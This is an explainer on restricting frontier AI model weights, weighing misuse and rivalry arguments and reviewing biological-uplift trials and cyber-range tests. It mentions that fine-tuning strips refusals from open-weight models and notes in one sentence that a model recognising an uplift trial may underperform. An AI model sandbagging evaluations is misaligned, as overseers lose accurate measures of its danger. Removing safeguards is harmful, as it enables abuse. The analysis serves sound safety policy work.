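# Restricting access to frontier AI model weights: the arguments from misuse and from rivalry with authoritarian states

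## What is restricted, who would restrict it, and the two arguments

Restrictions on access to frontier AI models limit who may download, use or study the most capable AI systems. Companies can set them for their own models, and governments can impose them on companies. Supporters give two main reasons. The misuse argument is that criminals or terrorists could use a very capable model to do great harm, or that the model could do such harm by itself. The rivalry argument is that a hostile authoritarian state could use such a model to gain military power or repress its own people.

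Much of the debate concerns the publication of model weights. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model. In October 2026, closed models held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis ranking, with open ones a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the capable open-weight models.

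Few people call for a ban on all open-weight models. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opposes one, and the chief executive of Anthropic, the best-known company not to sign the letter, says he has never wanted one. Even danielms, who would stop frontier development altogether, considers a ban unnecessary in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026). The dispute is about the most capable models and who should decide when one is too dangerous to release.

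### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A current AI model consists of a fixed set of arithmetic steps and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they hold what the model has learned. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Some open-weight models take a lot of hardware to run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records it as the largest open-weight release up to then, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out computing power, and Moonshot advises running the model on 64 or more AI chips.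 It can run on fewer. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes it working on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, and *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe for the widely used model-serving program vLLM, also recommends two servers for that chip. One server is not enough because eight H200s hold about 1.13 terabytes, which is less than the file, while sixteen hold 2.26. So a hobbyist cannot run Kimi K3 at home, but a university or a mid-sized company can, and so can a criminal group with the money to rent two servers. Hedlin notes that other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

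Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It requires at least the hardware needed to run the model, but costs far less than the original training. It can add skills, but also remove the refusals that a developer trained in. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, the main site where people share models, hosts thousands of versions from which users deliberately stripped every guardrail. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

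Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, describes the controls a developer loses by publishing the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten its filters when someone finds a way around them, ban users and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, such as a tendency to decline harmful requests, and AISI says these are often easy for anyone with the weights to reverse.

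Developers can also set conditions on released weights through a licence. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, sorts the licences into permissive ones, which allow nearly everything, and custom ones with conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to it, and Meta's licences for its Llama models forbid certain uses. Courts have tested few of these terms. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A licence can restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but neither argument is about that kind of user.

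A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. This is a reason to wait when in doubt. The strength of this reason depends on what would be lost by waiting and on whether the model will still be dangerous, or still be unusual, a year from now.

### The range of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, describes release as a series of steps, and a developer can stop at any step or move along them over time.

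| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | The developer | Everything; outsiders may not know the model exists | Unreleased models inside AI companies |
| Vetted access | The developer | Who the users are and what they want it for, plus everything under hosted access | A model skilled at hacking, open only to known security teams |
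| Hosted access | The developer | Filters, monitoring, usage limits, account bans, withdrawal | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Weights lent to selected parties | The developer and its partners | The choice of partners, and a legal claim if they break the agreement | The full GPT-2 in mid-2019 |
| Open weights | Anyone | The terms of a licence | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Fully open source | Anyone, along with the training data and code | The terms of a licence | Olmo 3, Pythia |

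Writers often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how much has been released. Without the training data and code, outsiders can run and alter a model but cannot repeat its training or check what went into it. Some releases fall in between, such as Lambert's example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company published much of the training data but not all. The missing data matters less when assessing danger, because the weights alone are enough to use and change the model.

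The main change comes when a developer moves from hosting a model to lending out its weights, because the file then leaves the developer's control. The developer can reverse any more restricted form of access, including hosted access.

In the top row, the developer does not publish the model but can go on using it, including to build the next one. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones and are the more urgent danger. If that is right, a rule against publishing weights would leave the most capable systems in use inside those companies. The rule would still address a real risk, because the people who could misuse a published model are mostly outside them.

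### Three things to restrict, and two kinds of gatekeeper

A rule about weights covers publishing, lending or selling them, and implies a duty to protect them from theft. A rule about hosted access covers who may open an account, from which country, and with which features. Research access is a looser category that includes training methods, unpublished results and jobs inside the laboratory. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and observes that ideas also spread when staff and interns change employers.

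Training methods and hosted access differ in their value to criminals and to rival states. A training method is of little use to a lone criminal, who has no data centre in which to apply it. To a state with its own laboratories and chips, the method may be worth more than the model's weights, because it also helps with building the next model. Hosted access can be useful to a criminal even for an afternoon, but a state that relies on it for anything important lets its opponent cut it off.

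So far, it has mostly been companies that restrict access to weights. According to Transformer, the decision to release an open-weight model rests on the developer's judgement alone, with no shared standards to guide it. One company can therefore publish what another considers too dangerous, as Özcan and colleagues complain, and the more careful company's restraint then achieves rather little. Companies also have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic declined to sign the July letter, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its sales of closed models. The accusation does not show that the safety concern is wrong, but it does show why many people would rather not leave the decision to a firm that profits from one of the outcomes.

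A government can bind every company in its territory, and it can act on grounds that no company would choose. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. The ban restricted hosted access by nationality and did not concern open weights.

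A government's authority ends at its border, though, and many of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government is best placed to stop their publication. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the Chinese leadership has not decided whether to do so. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

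### Where the arguments came from

In 2017, Bostrom published an early paper on whether openness in AI is good for the world. He concluded that in the near term it mostly is, since free software and shared ideas spread benefits cheaply. He was more concerned about the long term. If every developer has the same algorithms, they end up close together, and the leader can no longer pause without risking its lead. Suppose that making a very powerful system safe takes six months after it is otherwise finished. In a tight race, a team that spends those six months loses the lead to a less careful one. The same happens if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

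The paper also contains the core of the misuse argument. If biotechnology matures to the point where a destructive microbe is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against, the chance that somebody releases one grows with the number of people able to. For example, if each of 100 independent groups has a 1% chance of releasing the microbe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even if no group is especially malicious. This reasoning depends on attack being easier than defence. Where defence is easier, spreading the capability may help.

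Bostrom grants that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. It also lets outsiders examine a system's safety, which matters because builders can fool themselves about safety more easily than about abilities. He tentatively concludes that these benefits are outweighed by the harm of leaving a leading developer less free to slow down, though he welcomes openness about safety methods and goals. In his analysis, the rival is any careless developer, whatever its nationality. The current argument about rivalry between democracies and authoritarian states is narrower and adds a claim about which side is careful.

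OpenAI ran the first well-known trial of holding weights back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. The company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media (Solaiman et al., *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

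By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that its restraint gave it little control, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. GPT-2's weights cannot be recalled, like any other released weights, though this has turned out not to matter. I think the episode was partly a false alarm and partly a sensible rehearsal, but neither reading settles much about a model that can break into a computer network on its own.

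Toby Shevlane named the middle of the range in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets people interact with it in ways meant to allow safe uses but not dangerous ones. The developer must limit how people use the system and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosted access can do both, at least in principle. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer prevent modification or reverse-engineering, and so loses most of its ability to limit use.

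Sharing model weights with many people is close to publishing them, because the files can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its hosted release. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within days someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. That June, two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor.

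### The premises

Each argument is a chain, and each applies to a particular model at a particular time. The misuse argument runs as follows:

1. The model gives real uplift: people attempting something very harmful do substantially better with it than without it, or the model could do such harm on its own.
2. Safeguards fail once the weights are public, so that publication exposes people to a danger that hosted access would hold down.
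3. The danger is not already available from other models, tools or published information. The risk that a release adds to what exists is its marginal risk.
4. Restriction costs less than it saves.

If all four hold, the developer should not publish the weights, and a government may have grounds to stop it. The rivalry argument has a different set:

1. The state in question would gain something important from access.
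2. It cannot soon get the same thing elsewhere, for instance from its own laboratories.
3. Someone can enforce the restriction, against theft and evasion as well as open purchase.
4. The gatekeepers deserve more trust with the capability than the state they deny.

If these premises hold, the gatekeepers should keep the model from that state. They should therefore not publish the weights, since published weights reach every country.

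According to the misuse argument, withholding a model's weights is worthwhile when publishing them would be expected to cause more harm than offering only hosted access, and the difference exceeds the value people lose by not having the weights. That difference can be close to zero even for a very dangerous model, because criminals already have something as good or can do about as much harm by getting round the hosted safeguards. If they can get round the safeguards, the argument for withholding weights weakens, but there is then an argument for vetted access.

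Nobody needs to be certain of the premises, since even a 5% chance that a model would help someone start a pandemic could outweigh a good deal of lost convenience. People disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, while the July letter calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms. If test results were uncertain, the first rule would keep a model closed, while the second would allow its release.

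Rivalry with China can also be an argument against restriction. Hedlin argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own, or else it will cede the field to Chinese ones. Whether that works depends partly on how much harm the models could do if misused.

The following sections check the factual premises of both arguments in turn, beginning with uplift. The drawbacks of restriction and the trustworthiness of the gatekeepers come later because they bear on any restriction, whatever the reason for it.

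## Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon

The first premise of the misuse argument is that the model gives real uplift. Biological weapons worry supporters of restriction most, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after a single release. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test parts of the work, or harmless substitutes for it, and then judge how well the results apply to a real attempt.

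### From intent to attack

An attacker has to get through several stages, and advice matters more at some than at others.

| Stage | What a model's advice could change | What else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intent | Little, though it could make an ambitious plan look feasible | Motive |
| Planning | A lot: finding, explaining and combining published science | The ability to tell good advice from bad |
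| Obtaining materials and equipment | Some: knowing what is needed | Money, suppliers' checks |
| Laboratory work | Some: instructions, and help when something fails | Practised hands, a working laboratory, time |
| Production and release | Some, but this is the hardest part to test | Equipment, organisation, avoiding the police |

Zhang's 2026 Tsinghua University thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts possible attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model mostly supplies knowledge. It can make up for some missing skill and save some time, but it does not provide a laboratory. How much a model helps therefore depends on who is using it, and a result for untrained volunteers does not apply to a funded group that includes a biologist.

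Because an attacker needs every stage to work, the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each of five stages. The chance of getting through all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at two of the stages to 90%, the total rises to about 2.2%, which is nine times higher but still low. If the novice has no chance at one of the other stages, the total stays at zero despite the model's help. A model can therefore help a lot with planning while the risk from any one person remains small, and the danger then depends heavily on how many people try.

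### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest test. Specialists write questions about laboratory practice, a model answers them, and the testers compare its score with that of human experts. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since ten statements allow about a thousand different selections. A high score shows that the model has knowledge an expert would find useful, but it doesn't show whether a novice would know what to ask or be able to carry out the answer.

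In a planning exercise, participants spend hours or days writing a plan for part of an attack, some with a model and others with only the internet, and specialists mark the plans. This tests whether people can get useful information from a model and put it together. But nobody carries out the plans, so a specialist may give credit for one that would fail in practice.

Randomised laboratory trials most closely resemble a real attempt to make a biological weapon. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike, and check what each group produces from harmless materials. These trials take months, so the models tested are often out of date by the end. If few people in either group succeed, even a sizeable effect can be hard to distinguish from chance.

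Any of these tests can underestimate how much a model would help. If the model refuses to answer, the test measures its safeguards rather than the help someone could get once they were removed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

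### From no significant uplift to stricter safeguards

The first well-known studies found very little benefit from using a model. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND published an exercise in which 36 people planned large-scale attacks, with or without a model. The quality of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. Compared with participants who had no model, those using one of the two models tested wrote slightly better plans, and those using the other wrote slightly worse ones. The participants used ordinary public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them.

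OpenAI published its own trial in the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. In hindsight, the larger gain among the biologists deserved more attention than it got.

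Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models improved quickly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Virology Capabilities Test came out in 2025, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. In UK AISI's broader testing, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models released up to October 2025 scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions.

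Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, partly because of a planning exercise. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as notable. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report published with Opus 4, concludes from this trial and several other tests that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for the stricter safeguards. Under Anthropic's existing policy, this was enough to require them, and the company did not need to show that Opus 4 would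 enable an attack.

Two later studies tested novices more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues gave people without biology experience a range of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants had no scientific or technical background, and 47 had such a background and could program. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The model users also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

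UK AISI had non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with the internet group, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the model group's success rate would have been about 54%.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks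 that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool. The researchers did not tell participants how to do the tasks or which materials to choose.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

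The partial results favour the models. People who had them succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it. A fourfold gain like the one on computer-based tasks is unlikely for those models and those users.

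Several things could explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice a mistake. Some skills are easier to copy from a demonstration than from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many people also used the models poorly, or at least narrowly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, although those who used the models more did not do noticeably better. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

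Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks of the group with models. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which needed no laboratory skill. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who got that far had chosen correctly and only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had asked for several candidates and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis found that only 29 had a workable combination and method on their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% by the original count. Some of the people without a workable combination and method might have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% may be too high.

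Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This forecast is reasonable, so the 2025 trial is not good evidence that a current model is safe.

Biologists disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It estimates that learning simple manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without, learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. It argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

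The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without a model learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on practical skill. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. A real attacker would have to arrange a laboratory, but could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

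### Results from 2026

The newest evidence on closed models comes largely from their developers, and its focus has shifted from novices towards trained scientists. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote virology protocols. They averaged 0.64 of the available marks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. The judges considered even the best plans in Anthropic's human trials not fully workable.

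Anthropic treats Mythos 5, released a few months later, as able to help substantially with known weapons, but judged it to be below the threshold for new ones. It called the latter "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the danger of misuse in biology as one of the company's reasons for offering the public a separate, safeguarded version called Fable.

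*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the finding for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, calls for new tests, larger human trials and independent assessments. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for help with novel weapons since May. Their complaint is fair, because the company's judgement now depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its tests can barely show that. OpenAI has been trying new kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. Unlike a set of virology questions, these tests measure whether a model can do research.

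Open-weight models also do well on virology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company released with its first open-weight model in November, compares 13 open models. On the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test that do not need images, Beam scored 52%, Kimi K3 50.5% and the best model, GLM-5.2, 56.4%. Human experts scored 21.1%. On a separate test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored at least 48%, and a score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert.

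Reflection AI also gave twenty people without a scientific education five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans out of 100. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

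The data do not support so firm a conclusion. No group worked without AI, so the exercise could only compare the two models. That comparison suits the company's question of marginal risk but cannot measure uplift. The lone high score might be a fluke or the work of an unusually able person. Either way, it deserves more attention than the median because an attack needs only one person who succeeds. A sample of ten is far too small to show how common such people are. Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

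*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* summarizes the pattern across model generations as large uplift for information, substantial uplift for design, and low and uncertain uplift for the whole process from idea to weapon. A given frontier model therefore probably improves the plans of both novices and experts. It is still unknown whether it makes a completed weapon noticeably more likely, and the best laboratory evidence is about models more than a year old.

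### Biological design models

Biological design models are relevant as well as chatbots. They learn from large collections of genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new ones. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, cite a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. Such tools usually require an expert operator, which has limited their use by amateurs.

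Lee and colleagues, at RAND, tested whether general-purpose models could do the expert's part. Many of the seven models scored around 80% at naming a suitable tool for a given function, but did worse when the question included a realistic scenario. The models could operate two of the tools, but not reliably, often because they made mistakes handling data. Restricting general-purpose models might therefore also limit who can use the specialised ones, even those that are free to download.

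Developers of design models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model with published weights, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. A model trained this way should be worse at designing such viruses. The loss is small for most other research but not for vaccine research. The measure is weaker when the weights are public, because somebody who has the missing sequences can fine-tune the model on them. That takes more expertise than asking a chatbot to drop its refusals, so the exclusion is a bigger obstacle to novices than to a well-equipped laboratory.

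### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Even real uplift might be acceptable if the same models helped defenders more, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that they would. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could let people quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. He wants models tested before release to determine whether this worry is justified.

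The claim about defence is stronger than the claim about attack. A model may shorten the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to a large part of the population. The claim about attack is a forecast, and novices with 2025 models were far from fulfilling it in the Active Site trial. Governments can also prepare before an attack by stockpiling masks, cleaning indoor air, watching for new diseases and having DNA suppliers check their orders. Most of these measures work against many pathogens, but governments have to pay for them beforehand, and publishing a model's weights does not make them do so. None of the uplift trials measured how much models help defenders, so the testing that Amodei asks for would have to cover both attack and defence.

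Vaccine developers and public health agencies are known institutions, so a company can give them hosted or vetted access. AI's defensive value in biology is therefore a weak reason to publish weights, unless most of the useful defenders are people no company would approve.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander accepts much of the danger and still opposes acting early. He argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt somebody. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, which might mean two deaths from a campaign that would otherwise have caused one. He expects governments to respond by banning open-weight models in a panic, long before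 anybody could wipe out a town. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and fail anyway.

Alexander himself gives the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in effectiveness. The chance of this depends heavily on the speed of progress, as an example with invented numbers shows. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and effectiveness doubles every year, the interval lasts nine years and the chance that it passes without an attempt is about 1%. If effectiveness doubles every month, the interval lasts nine months and the chance is nearly 70%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and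 that hacking alone will get people's attention.

His argument also assumes that harm grows smoothly. That is plausible for poisons and for agents like anthrax, which do not spread easily between people and, as he rightly says, do not scale. But Amodei is worried about contagious viruses. An attacker using one may fail completely several times and then cause a pandemic, without a smaller attack that kills two people in between. Failed attempts could still serve as a warning if the police found them and could tell that a model had helped.

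A developer that hosts its model can get such a warning before anybody is hurt. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. If the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen how they used it.

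A warning also comes too late for models that are already public. After a first small attack, a government could forbid new releases, but the model that helped the attacker would stay available, along with every better one published before the ban. Waiting for a warning is safe only if none of those models can help someone carry out a far worse attack.

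## Testing whether a model helps someone attack computer networks

Because a computer attack needs no laboratory work, a model that can run commands can carry out the whole attack. Testers can give the model a copy of a company's network and see whether it breaks in, rather than asking specialists whether its plan would work. This makes the evidence on uplift firmer than in biology, although the copies differ from real networks in important ways.

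### How the UK AI Security Institute tests models

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a suite of 96 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. To compare models over time, AISI uses 70 of them: 18 pitched at people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 at apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 at practitioners with three to ten years and 8 at experts with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task.

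In a narrow task, somebody has already isolated the problem, but a real intruder has to find and solve a long series of problems, so small differences in skill compound. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one, it completes the attack about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time. Real steps are not independent and a model can often retry, but the arithmetic helps explain why a modest improvement on narrow tasks can come with a sudden jump in success on whole attacks.

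AISI also tests models on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model attempts the whole series of steps in an attack. The best known is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps a model completes, so even a failed run shows how far the model got. It does not always show why the model failed. The model may lack hacking skill, or it may be unable to keep a long task on course. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

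These ranges leave out much of what protects a real company. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. The builders also planted the weaknesses, so there is always a way in. A model that completes The Last Ones can take over a small, badly defended network once it has a foothold. Plenty of real organisations have networks like that, but a well-run bank does not.

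Results also depend on the software around the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that when the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models, only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network. A cheap harness, a program that organises a model's work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A model's failure in such a test is therefore weak evidence that its weights are safe to publish, because anyone who has them can keep improving the harness for years.

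### The rise in 2026

In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed about half, and one had become the first to complete an expert-level task. AISI also estimated the length of the tasks that models could complete 50% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. This length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

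Two closed models then scored much higher in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, compared with 48.6% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten runs. Neither could yet complete Cooling Tower. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three.

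A success rate of three in ten understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. Four independent attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7^4). On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, which the ranges do not simulate.

AISI responded by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, has a dedicated workstation for administrators and runs automated protection software. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but the model had no login for it. Its only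 instruction was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research division's Windows machines.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved this test in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools,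 which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the test conditions, most of which made the models' task easier than a real attack.

| Condition | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The developer's safeguards were off | Easier than with the public, hosted model; much like using open weights with the refusals removed |
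| No people or AI systems responded to alerts | Easier |
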